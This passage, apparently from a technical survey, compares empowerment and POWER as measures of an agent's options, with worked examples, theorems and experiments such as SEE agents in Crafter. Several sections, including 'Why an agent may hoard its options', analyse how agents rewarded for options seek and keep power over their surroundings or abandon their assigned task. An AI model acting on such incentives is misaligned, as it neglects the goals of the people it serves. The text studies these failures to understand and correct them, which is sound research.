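where $I$ is the mutual information between skill and future state, in nats. If the skills are the best possible for this purpose, $I$ is the starting state's empowerment. The denominator is about 2, so each nat guarantees about half a unit of average reward.

The table applies the theorem to the three halls, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a variance of 17 because the environment has 17 states.

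| Hall | Empowerment (nats) | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2.09 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.62 | 3.82 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee holds by a wide margin, partly because the size of the rewards depends on the total number of states, including unreachable ones. A perfect agent does at least as well as one limited to a fixed set of skills, so the theorem also gives a lower bound on POWER under this reward distribution.

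### How the proof works

The proof compares the return of one skill with the average return of all the skills. Whatever the rewards are, the agent's best skill earns at least as much as the larger of these two returns. Both have a mean of 0 over many draws of the rewards, so the expected value of the larger is half the expected gap between them.

The gap is a weighted sum of normal rewards, so it is also normally distributed. Its standard deviation is the length of the difference between the two occupancies, with each state's entry scaled by the standard deviation of its reward. The gap's average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, and half of that is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. The agent therefore gains more if its skills lie farther from their average.

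The rest of the proof shows that skills that carry a lot of information must lie far from their average. By a known inequality, KL divergence is at most $\ln(1+x)$, where $x$ is a squared measure of the difference between two distributions. Since $\ln(1+x) \le c\sqrt{x}$, the mutual information is at most $c$ times the typical length of the differences.

The first half of the argument uses only one skill and the average, so it ignores most of the agent's choices. This loosens the guarantee more as the number of skills grows. Suppose each of $K$ doors leads to its own target, the variance is $K$, and we ignore the time spent at the start. With two doors, the agent earns 0.80 on average and the guarantee is 0.34. With a hundred doors, it earns 25.1 and the guarantee is only 2.3. Ji and colleagues likewise found that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinguishable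 regions.

Because the rewards have a mean of 0, $J$ measures only the benefit of being able to choose. The variance of each state's reward depends on the number of states so that an arbitrary relabeling doesn't change the result. If we split every state into two and divide each skill's time equally between the halves, the variance of each state's reward doubles and the distribution of returns stays the same. If each reward's variance were fixed at 1, the variance of the returns would fall by half. Because the rewards are independent and equally variable, any difference between two skills' occupancies can lead to different returns.

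The theorem also assumes that when the task arrives, the agent immediately recognizes the best skill and stops seeking empowerment. If the agent keeps seeking empowerment, the exception that Salge and colleagues noted still applies.

### Related evidence from people and language models

An earlier theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) concerns a person with an AI assistant. If both look far enough ahead, the square root of the person's effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. The proof also assumes that goals don't favor particular states, that every state is reachable, and that the person tends to choose better actions more often than worse ones.

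Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used that theorem to motivate a test of language-model agents. They estimated effective empowerment from records of the agents' behaviour in text games, web browsing and tool use, and found that it correlated strongly with average task performance. The games came close to meeting the theorem's assumptions, because goals were drawn at random from the free squares of a grid or from the 81 arrangements of a four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

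These results are good evidence that capable agents influence their surroundings more, but weaker evidence that an agent should move to states with high *potential* empowerment. For example, an agent stuck in a loop has low effective empowerment and fails its task, but poor planning may explain both.

### Distinguishable futures can be worth less

A skill's reward is proportional to the time it spends in rewarding states. KL divergence measures how easily an observer could tell one skill's outcomes from another's. Reward and KL divergence can rank two states differently, even when rewards favor no state.

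Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. The first offers two skills, each of which reaches its own target with certainty. The second offers three skills, each of which reaches its intended target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. If we ignore time at the start, the first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.57. But the best skill earns 0.95 on average from the second state and 0.80 from the first.

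This comparison isn't quite fair, because the variance of the rewards is 3 in the second case and 2 in the first. If the variance is 1 in both, the first state also gives slightly more reward, 0.564 compared with 0.550. If we then change the three skills slightly, so that each succeeds with probability 0.8 and misses to each side with probability 0.1, the second state gives more reward again, at 0.592. Its empowerment is still only 0.66 bits, so an agent that maximized empowerment would choose the worse place to wait. POWER and empowerment can also disagree in this way for other distributions of goals.

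Occasional misses reduce information much more than reward. With three targets, an 80% success rate preserves 70% of the average gain in reward from perfect control, but only 42% of the information.

### Many futures in a small space

In a continuous world, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still be nearly useless. Suppose a robot can stop its hand at any of a million points within a millimeter of a fixed spot, and its sensors can distinguish them all. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the hand reaches its point in one step and then stays there, the robot has 17.9 bits of empowerment. A robot that must choose between two rooms ten meters apart has 0.9 bits.

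Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per meter. The first robot's choices can then differ by at most 0.0018 in average reward, while the second robot's can differ by as much as 9. Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable skills can fit in a ball, however small, so empowerment can grow without limit while the possible gain from choosing among the skills shrinks toward zero.

This doesn't contradict their guarantee, which assumes that each state's reward is independent of its neighbors'. If a million neighboring points had unrelated rewards, precise control over the hand would be very valuable. But in most physical tasks, moving an object by a thousandth of a millimeter hardly matters. Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues did, keeps empowerment finite, but the definition doesn't connect the amount of noise to the scale on which rewards change.

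*Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) notes a related problem in practice, that methods based on mutual information can learn skills that are easy to tell apart but don't take the agent far from its starting point. To fix this, it replaces KL divergence with *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance, two skills' average rewards can't differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between their occupancies. The million hand positions would add almost nothing to this measure because they are so close together.

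*METRA* (2023) uses the same distance in a version of mutual information, so its agent learns skills that lead to places that are far apart as well as different. Yang and colleagues show that one algorithm of this kind can in theory find every policy that is best for some task, which mutual information alone doesn't achieve. These methods need a suitable measure of distance between states, and choosing one means judging which differences are likely to matter.

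Ji and colleagues prove with examples that the guarantee fails in some continuous worlds, but they don't show how often it fails in useful tasks. In the continuous simulated worlds of Garg and colleagues, the empowerment bonus improved results on moving a cube, crossing the ant maze and crossing the teleporter maze, even when the agents already had a coverage bonus.

### Goals that favor some states

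The guarantee also depends on rewards varying equally in every respect. Ji and colleagues replaced independent rewards with ones that may vary a lot in some patterns and little in others. The guaranteed gain is then smaller, because it is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, the standard deviation of the pattern that varies least. If some pattern never varies, this factor is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

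The gain itself can disappear in hall B. Suppose its four rooms always give the same reward, although the amount changes from goal to goal. The agent still has 1.8 bits of empowerment, but its choice of door makes no difference to its reward. Ji and colleagues prove that such reward distributions exist for any number of skills, even if the total variance of the rewards stays fixed. Or suppose that all goals concern the two rooms beyond hall A. An agent that goes to hall B for its higher empowerment can then no longer reach either room, even though this world is small and the agent controls every move.

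*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a human example. A family that has a child has fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but an assistant that discouraged the family from having children to preserve those choices would do harm. The family cares much more about some parts of its future than others, and a count of its distinguishable futures doesn't reflect this. Empowerment ignores differences that the agent can't sense, so a designer who knows what matters could let the agent's sensors detect only that. But the measure would then depend on the task.

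## When do empowerment and average value choose differently?

An agent in a hall where it can enter any of $n$ rooms at will has $\log_2 n$ bits of empowerment. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is $n/(n+1)$. Both numbers rise with $n$, so both measures rank any two such halls the same way. The rankings can differ when the agent has to gamble on which hall it will be in, or when its control is unreliable. They can also differ because most versions of empowerment ignore what happens on the way to the final state, and because an agent may control things that don't matter to any goal.

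### Gambling for more rooms

Suppose an agent that doesn't yet know its goal can wait in a hall with four rooms or take a gamble. With probability $p$ the gamble leads to a hall with 1,024 rooms, and otherwise to a hall with only one. (The example is invented, and its arithmetic doesn't come from a published source.)

The four-room hall has 2 bits of empowerment, the large hall has 10 and the one-room hall has 0. The gamble's expected empowerment is therefore $10p$ bits, which is more than 2 when $p$ is above 0.2. Their POWER values are 0.8, 0.999 and 0.5, so the gamble has the higher expected POWER only when $p$ is above about 0.60. At $p = 0.3$, an agent that maximizes expected empowerment takes the gamble and gets an average reward of 0.65, instead of the 0.80 it would get in the four-room hall.

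Turner and colleagues also compare actions by the expected POWER of the states they lead to. Averaging is fair to empowerment too, because computing empowerment for the gamble as a whole gives the same result. The agent's choice of room takes effect with probability $p$ and is otherwise lost, and a channel like this has a capacity of $10p$ bits.

The measures differ because each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit of empowerment, while the best reward can never exceed 1. Going from four rooms to 1,024 adds 8 bits but only 0.2 of POWER. Going from four rooms to one removes only 2 bits but 0.3 of POWER.

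*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) works out what an agent should do if it has the same chance of learning its true goal at every step. Until it learns the goal, it should maximize a weighted sum of the average reward and the average optimal value of the states it passes through. An agent that expects to learn its goal right after the gamble should therefore choose by average optimal value, and with uniform rewards it should refuse the gamble unless $p$ is above 0.60.

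That threshold depends heavily on how the rewards vary, as the table shows. The last row assumes that exactly one of the 1,029 rooms has a reward.

| Quantity the agent averages | One room | Four rooms | 1,024 rooms | Takes the gamble when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Best reward, uniform | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| Best reward, normal | 0 | 1.03 | 3.25 | 0.32 |
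| Best reward, exponential | 1 | 2.08 | 7.51 | 0.17 |
| Best reward, one rewarding room | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.003 |

With exponential rewards, small rewards are common, large ones are rare and there is no upper limit. The best of $n$ such rewards grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$, so an agent that maximizes empowerment makes nearly the right decision. With one rewarding room, value is proportional to the number of rooms, and the same agent is far too cautious. (Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, so the normal and exponential rows are averages of the same kind but not POWER itself.)

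A designer can also undo the logarithm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* measures a person's power in bits but has the robot minimize a quantity that shrinks as the bits increase. If the paper's three parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty are all 1, a person who can attain any of $n$ goals with certainty contributes $1/n$ to that quantity. By this standard, the robot should take the gamble on a person's behalf only if $p$ is above 0.75.

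### Unreliable control

Now compare a hall with two rooms, which the agent enters at will, and a hall with three rooms, where its aim is imperfect. In the second hall it reaches the room it aims for with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. (This comparison is also invented.)

The two-room hall has 1 bit of empowerment and a POWER of 0.667. In the three-room hall, the agent's misses leave 0.76 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so empowerment is $\log_2 3 - 0.76$, or 0.83 bits. The best of three uniform rewards averages 0.75 and the other two average 0.375, so POWER is $0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.375$, or 0.694. An agent that maximizes empowerment waits in the two-room hall, although its average reward would be higher in the three-room hall.

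Ji and colleagues found the same kind of reversal for normally distributed rewards. With uniform rewards, it happens when the agent's aim succeeds between about 78% and 90% of the time. Below that range the two-room hall is better by both measures, and above it the three-room hall is better by both.

A miss lowers the agent's reward only when it happens. But even rare misses make every outcome weaker evidence of what the agent chose, since an agent that ends up in the first room might have been aiming for the second.

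### What happens along the way

The original definition of empowerment involves only the state after $n$ steps, whereas value includes the rewards collected on the way there. Turner and colleagues object that the horizon $n$ is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount rate.

In one example from Turner and colleagues, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon $n$ is even, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. This happens at a hub with two side rooms if the agent has to return to the hub after each visit. After an odd number of steps, the agent can be in either side room, so the hub's empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it can only be in the hub, so the empowerment is 0. The hub's POWER does converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and with uniform rewards its limit is 7/12.

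Another example compares two starting states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its route. In a simple version, the agent passes through one of two black rooms and then stays in one of two red rooms. From the first starting state, each black room leads to a different red room, so the agent has only two possible routes. From the second, the agent can reach either red room from either black room.

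Both starting states have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, because the agent could always be in either of two places. But it can pick the better black room and the better red room independently only from the second state. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.5$, POWER is 0.617 for the first state and 0.667 for the second.

Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment might be fixed by measuring the information that actions carry about the whole trajectory. The first starting state has two possible trajectories, so its empowerment would be 1 bit, and the second has four, so its empowerment would be 2 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *trajectory empowerment* and notes that it is never lower than the endpoint version, because seeing the intermediate states can't make it harder to work out what the agent did.

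Adding up the agent's influence at each step can miss influence that comes only from a sequence of actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. It observes 0 after the first choice. After the second, it observes 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. If both choices are random, neither choice alone has a measurable effect on the next observation, but together they control 1 bit.

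The version of empowerment that Ji and colleagues use, with a random stopping time, solves only one of these problems. It averages over odd and even steps, so the hub's empowerment converges to half a bit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But it still uses only a single state from each trial, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ both starting states in the black-and-red example have half a bit of empowerment.

Trajectory empowerment has its own drawback because it counts every route as a separate outcome. On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, an agent can reach 13 cells in two steps but has 25 ways of moving, so counting routes instead of cells raises its empowerment from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. Stepping left and then waiting now counts as different from waiting and then stepping left, though few goals would depend on that difference.

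### Control over things that no goal concerns

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how far control and usefulness can diverge. A person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and a board of seven switches, and wants to get into one particular room. A robot that doesn't know which room it is must choose whether to enable the doors or the switches. The person then has three steps.

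Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute trajectory empowerment for a person who can react to each new state. This is close to the feedback-aware measure in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), which works better in noisy environments. If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each of three steps. That gives $8^3$ trajectories, or 9 bits, but the person can't get into any room. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits, and the person is certain to get what they want.

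A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore turns on the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap between the two scores grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

Counting whole trajectories raises both scores but doesn't cause the reversal. After three steps, the switches could be in any of 64 arrangements, which gives 6 bits of endpoint empowerment. With working doors, the person could be in any of five places, which gives 2.32 bits.

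POWER gives the right answer here only if someone has already left the switches out of the goals. If the person is equally likely to want any one of the four rooms, the hub has a POWER of 1 with working doors and 0 with working switches. But suppose we instead assign an independent uniform reward to every combination of position and switch settings. A very patient person could reach all 128 arrangements of the switches, so POWER would be about 0.99 with working switches and 0.83 with working doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals do leave out most details. For example, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies.

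### From attaining goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove a link between goals and empowerment, with *goal revelation* as its middle term. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory that results when they pursue it, so it measures how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching. In the example, goal revelation is 2 bits with working doors, because the room the person enters shows which of the four goals they have. With working switches it is 0, because the person keeps trying doors that don't open and nothing changes, whatever their goal.

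To measure attainment they use a score from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal $g$, the person's *capability* $C_g$ is the probability that they would attain the goal if they pursued it, with an optional discount for delay. The person's *individual power* is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where the exponent $\zeta$ is at least 1, and larger values favor reliable success at a few goals over doubtful success at many. A person who is certain to attain any of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of individual power.

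The result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B \ \le\ \text{goal revelation} \ \le\ \text{information from actual behaviour} \ \le\ \text{empowerment}$$

The floor $B$ depends only on individual power and the number of goals $N$. Suppose that $\zeta = 1$, the goals are equally likely and no trajectory satisfies two of them. An observer can then guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal they attained. If the person succeeds with an average probability $c$, the guess is right at least that often, and a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

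$$B = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $c$. (If $c$ is no better than a random guess, $B$ is 0.) With four goals, the floor is 2 bits if the person always succeeds, 1.37 bits at a success rate of 90% and only 0.21 bits at 50%.

The next inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so a trajectory can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. The last one holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviours, including the person's actual one. Someone pursuing one of $N$ goals never needs more than $\log_2 N$ bits of influence, so empowerment beyond that doesn't help them.

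If a person can attain many distinct goals, their empowerment must be high. This implication runs in the opposite direction to Ji and colleagues' guarantee and doesn't need their assumption that rewards favor no state. It can't be reversed, because high empowerment alone doesn't imply that the person can attain even one goal.

For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a second lower bound on goal revelation. It can be calculated from how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals an average trajectory satisfies, both of which come from records of people using a system. For example, if there are 100 goals, people succeed 60% of the time and an average trajectory satisfies five goals, goal revelation is at least 1.65 bits. They recommend using this number to monitor a system but not to train one, because rewarding a system based on the measurement would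 corrupt the measurement.

### An interface that does the wrong thing

Goal revelation can be high even if the person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that works 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Its goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wiring so that each request produces the result meant for the other, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer can still tell the two requests apart. But the person's chance of success falls from 90% to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

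The swap changes neither empowerment nor POWER, so this example doesn't separate them. A perfect agent would notice the swap and make the opposite request, so its optimal value stays the same. The swap does lower on-policy value, the value for a person who keeps using the interface as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar problem with keyboards, where shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information a keypress carries about its immediate effect. The earlier researchers assumed that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface and added a term to the objective to penalize this.

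### A test on random environments

Designed examples don't show how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person has eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which is a goal. Each action's outcome probabilities are random, with every set equally likely. The person gets one step and takes the action most likely to achieve their goal.

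They set $\zeta = 1$ and used no discount, so their attainment score is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g \max_a P(g \mid a)$$

The score ranks states in the same order as an average optimal value. For each goal $g$, $\max_a P(g \mid a)$ is the state's optimal value when $g$ has a reward of 1 and the other outcomes have 0. The sum is therefore five times the average optimal value over the five goals. Multiplying by five, taking a logarithm and converting the score to the floor $B$ all preserve the order of the states, the last because $B$ always rises with $I$ here. If the outcomes were absorbing, like the rooms beyond the halls, the average would be exactly the state's POWER for an agent equally likely to want any one of them.

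Within an environment, the Kendall correlation between empowerment and average optimal value was 0.58 on average. This correlation is the share of pairs of states that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The two scores therefore agreed on about 79% of pairs and disagreed on the other 21%.

Noise must account for that disagreement. With only one step, the agent can't control its route, and since every outcome is a goal, none of its control is irrelevant. The difference in scale doesn't matter because the test ranks states and involves no gambles between them. If every action had a guaranteed outcome, both measures would rank states by the number of outcomes the person could reach. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues made the results of actions more predictable, the correlation between goal revelation and the floor rose from 0.62 to 0.72. With more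 actions and outcomes, it fell to 0.56.

All 50,000 states obeyed the chain of inequalities. They averaged 0.59 bits of empowerment, 0.50 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.27 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the test favors agreement because it has no irrelevant switches and no swapped wiring. Adding enough of either could remove the agreement entirely.

### When individual power exceeds empowerment

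The average individual power in these random states was 1.23 bits, about twice their empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that individual power is never below empowerment in one-step problems of this kind, if $\zeta = 1$ and the person always acts optimally. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), noted that the two have the same range and are equal in some edge cases, such as when a person can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty.

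Treating empowerment as a radius makes the proof short. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. Dividing these highest probabilities by $Z$ gives a probability distribution that we can use as a center. No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as this center does, so every action's divergence from it is at most $\log_2 Z$, which is the individual power. The best center gives a radius no larger than this, so empowerment is at most the individual power.

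In the damaged lamp box, individual power with $\zeta = 1$ equals the logarithm of total reachability, so it is again 0.58 bits, while empowerment is 0.32 bits.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* recommends $\zeta = 2$, which penalizes unreliable outcomes more heavily. If each room is a goal, hall B still has 2 bits of individual power, but hall C has −3. The three-room hall with imperfect aim still has more power than the two-room hall, at 1.12 bits compared with 1. The two-room hall, which has the higher empowerment, would have more individual power only if $\zeta$ were above about 2.5.

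### People and agents that make mistakes

Empowerment and POWER assume that the agent can make full use of its options. If people make mistakes, adding options can reduce the chance that they get what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* models a person who is more likely to pick the option they want than any other, but might pick any of them. Suppose they are about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any given alternative. With $\zeta = 2$, their individual power is 1.60 bits for a menu of four options, reaches a maximum of 2.40 bits at 19 options and falls to −1.40 bits at 1,024. This person therefore has more power with a single option (0 bits) than with 1,024, whereas empowerment and POWER with uniform rewards keep rising as the menu grows.

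A person's mistakes also give a robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In another example from the paper, a person orders a robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89, including a small discount for delay. If the robot asks for confirmation once, and starts over if the answers don't match, the person's capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment has no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

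Turner and colleagues make a similar correction to POWER. They point out that some policy would have a reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say she has the power to win. In their example, an agent has astronomically many actions. In the left state, half of the actions lead to one room and half to another. In the right state, one action leads to a first room, one to a second, and all the others to a third.

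With uniform rewards, the right state has a POWER of 3/4 and the left state 2/3. The right state also has more empowerment, 1.58 bits compared with 1. But an agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the two special actions. Turner and colleagues' corrected measure replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. For this agent, the right state's corrected POWER falls to 1/2, while the left state's stays at 2/3. Effective empowerment, computed for the behaviours the agent has learned, is also higher in the left state, at 1 bit compared with 0.

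## What do agents rewarded for empowerment do?

Rankings of states aren't enough to predict how a trained agent will behave, because the agent acts on an estimate of its empowerment and has to form that estimate while it is still learning what it can do. Until recently, researchers could observe this only in small environments.

### Early agents

Jung and colleagues gave an agent a simulated pendulum and no task. The agent learned a model of how the pendulum moved, and at each step it took the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum upright and balanced it there, behavior that a designer would normally have to reward. Near the upright position, small differences in the motor's push soon lead to very different movements, so the agent has more distinguishable futures. Jung and colleagues say the method suits problems where the aim is to keep a system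 "alive" and failure means a loss of control. They compare the agent to a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick, not knowing where the ball will go.

They also mapped empowerment for a taxi on a small grid, with a passenger waiting at one of four marked squares. Three-step empowerment was generally highest near the center, but it also rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination, because picking someone up or dropping them off gave the taxi an extra way to change the world. These squares are also the subgoals of the taxi's usual task, although the calculation used no information about that task.

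In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let an agent rebuild its surroundings in a three-dimensional block world modeled on Minecraft. Agents with different bodies built different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agent first secured its own survival and then made more of the world accessible. The researchers estimated empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, so the agent could cope with the same danger differently in two runs of the same world.

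### One policy to measure empowerment and another to seek it

In October 2026, *Scaling Empowered Agents* reported agents that maximize empowerment in much larger worlds. Its algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies side by side.

The first policy learns skills. As in Gregor and colleagues' method, each skill has a code and earns more reward when its code is easier to recognize from the result. In SEE, a classifier predicts the code from the state in which the skill began and a later state. A critic learns to predict how much reward each skill will earn. If the critic's predictions are accurate, their average over the skills can't exceed the empowerment of the starting state, so SEE estimates empowerment by averaging the predictions for eight random skills.

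The second policy, which we can call the seeking policy, receives that estimate as its reward at every step. In hall B, it would earn about 2 bits per step once the skills had learned to use all four doors.

In every training episode, the seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps, and then one randomly chosen skill takes over for the rest. The skills are therefore trained where the seeking policy goes, which is also where SEE most needs accurate estimates. The paper proves that if the classifier is always perfect, this kind of training can only improve the skills, but a trained network is never perfect.

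### Staying near the ball

One test world is a walled arena with a ball and a simulated four-legged "ant". The researchers first defined empowerment over all 42 state features, including joint angles. The seeking policy walked the ant to the middle of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then moved it from there in different directions.

They then defined empowerment over the position of the ball alone. Now the seeking policy took the ant to the ball and stayed close to it, and the skills kicked the ball in different directions. The ant had the same body and the same arena in both versions, so the change of destination came mainly from the change of definition. (The second version was also easier in one respect, because the ant started four-fifths of the way from its usual corner to the ball.)

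In a third test, a robot gripper could move three blocks that lay in a corner, and empowerment was measured only over the blocks' positions, which took nine numbers to describe. The gripper moved behind the blocks and waited there until a skill took over and knocked them away.

The researchers compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, a 2020 method that learns a simplified model of how actions affect the future. In the first ant test, agents trained with Mohamed and Rezende's method or LatentGCE barely moved. In the second test, LatentGCE agents sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where empowerment should be low. Neither method had complete public code, so the researchers wrote part or all of each one themselves. Their version of LatentGCE found the upright position of a pendulum, which suggests it worked at least on simple problems.

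### Tools, shelter and survival

The largest test used Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. The agent observes 1,345 numbers at each step and chooses one of 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. The researchers used these to evaluate the agent but never to reward it.

SEE agents unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic reward. The paper describes the amount of training as equal, at a billion steps, but its list of settings gives two billion, plus 0.9 extra simulated steps for each. SEE's lead may therefore be partly due to more experience. The achievement count also covers both phases of an episode, although the seeking policy controls only the first 100 of up to 1,000 steps.

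More importantly, the researchers defined empowerment in this game to include only the agent's inventory, because they didn't want the agent to learn skills such as lowering its own health. The inventory has twelve entries, six for materials and six for tools, and obtaining each of these for the first time is an achievement. Four more achievements involve placing something made from materials in the inventory. So 16 of the 22 achievements change exactly the numbers that the agent is trying to control. The agent still had to discover how to change them, which is hard in Crafter, but the researchers had already chosen the numbers for it.

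In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Depending on which skill it then followed, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, defeated an enemy or slept. Early in training, agents also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The detailed examples come from selected episodes, but agents in all five training runs modified their surroundings in some way.

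The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Health isn't part of this version of empowerment, but a dead agent can't change its inventory, so death reduces its empowerment to zero. A comparison agent, rewarded with 1 for every step it stayed alive, learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. A drive to survive therefore doesn't explain the tool-making, but a drive to control one's inventory gives a direct reason for it.

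### Which parts of SEE matter

The researchers removed or replaced parts of SEE to test which ones it needed. When they trained the two policies in separate episodes from the same starting state, the skills were no longer practiced where the seeking policy went. The seeking policy then failed to reach the blocks or the middle of the arena, and it unlocked few achievements in Crafter.

The form of the classifier was also critical. SEE's classifier compares two states by subtracting one learned description from the other, so a skill has to produce a sustained change to be recognizable. With a more flexible classifier, the skills barely moved the ball. Over all of training, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 under SEE. Yet in the first ant test, the flexible classifier produced higher empowerment estimates than SEE because it could identify skills from tiny movements.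 The researchers also measured distances and achievements because a rising estimate is poor evidence that an agent is gaining useful control.

Neither version of the classifier worked in every environment. One trains only on pairs of states that begin where a skill began, as the definition of empowerment requires. It worked best in Crafter, but in the first ant test it led to the same fixation on tiny movements. The other trains on pairs from anywhere along a path. It worked in the ant tests, but in Crafter the empowerment estimate collapsed even though the agent unlocked many achievements.

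The last comparison tests one term in the skill reward. Turning the classifier's raw scores into probabilities requires subtracting a term that depends on the scores of all the other skills. The reward doesn't estimate information without this term, but the term also discourages exploration. SEE leaves it out for the first 30% of training and phases it in over the next 50%. Agents trained entirely without the term unlocked more than nine achievements, the best result in the paper, but their reward didn't estimate empowerment. Agents trained with it from the start unlocked far fewer. SEE's seven or eight achievements are therefore partly due to early exploration with a reward that didn't yet measure empowerment.

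### Why an agent may hoard its options

In all three continuous tests, the seeking policy went to the place with the most options and stayed there. An agent with a task can do the same, even when staying means giving up the task.

Suppose an agent in a hall can stay there or enter one of three rooms. It can be in any of four places after one step, so the hall has 2 bits of empowerment. The agent can't leave a room once it enters, so the rooms have zero empowerment. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in any of the rooms, so it gains nothing by waiting to see which one is best. The designer adds a bonus of $\beta$ per bit of empowerment at every step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

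If the agent waits forever, it collects $2\beta$ at every step, for a discounted total of

$$\frac{2\beta}{1-0.9} = 20\beta$$

If it enters a room at once, it collects the hall's bonus for one step and the room's reward from then on:

$$2\beta + \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 2\beta + 9$$

Waiting forever is better when $18\beta$ is more than 9, or when $\beta$ is above 0.5. At $\beta = 0.6$, for example, waiting is worth 12 and entering is worth 10.2. Waiting for a while and then entering gives a total in between, so above the threshold the best policy is never to enter.

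Changing the discount factor wouldn't help, because the agent gets $2\beta$ per step in the hall and 1 per step in a room, and the threshold for $\beta$ is the same however those steps are discounted. Giving the hall more options makes the problem worse. With 15 rooms and a wait action, the hall has 4 bits of empowerment, and any $\beta$ above 0.25 keeps the agent there.

An agent that is still waiting for its task should stay in the hall, but an empowerment bonus keeps rewarding it for staying there after the task arrives.

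### Paying for changes in empowerment

A designer can reward changes in empowerment instead of its level by adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, where the score $\Phi$ is empowerment. This is also the fix for the soccer agent that kept touching the ball. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) calls $\Phi$ a *potential* and proves that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any $\Phi$. It also proves that no other addition to the reward for each move does so in every environment.

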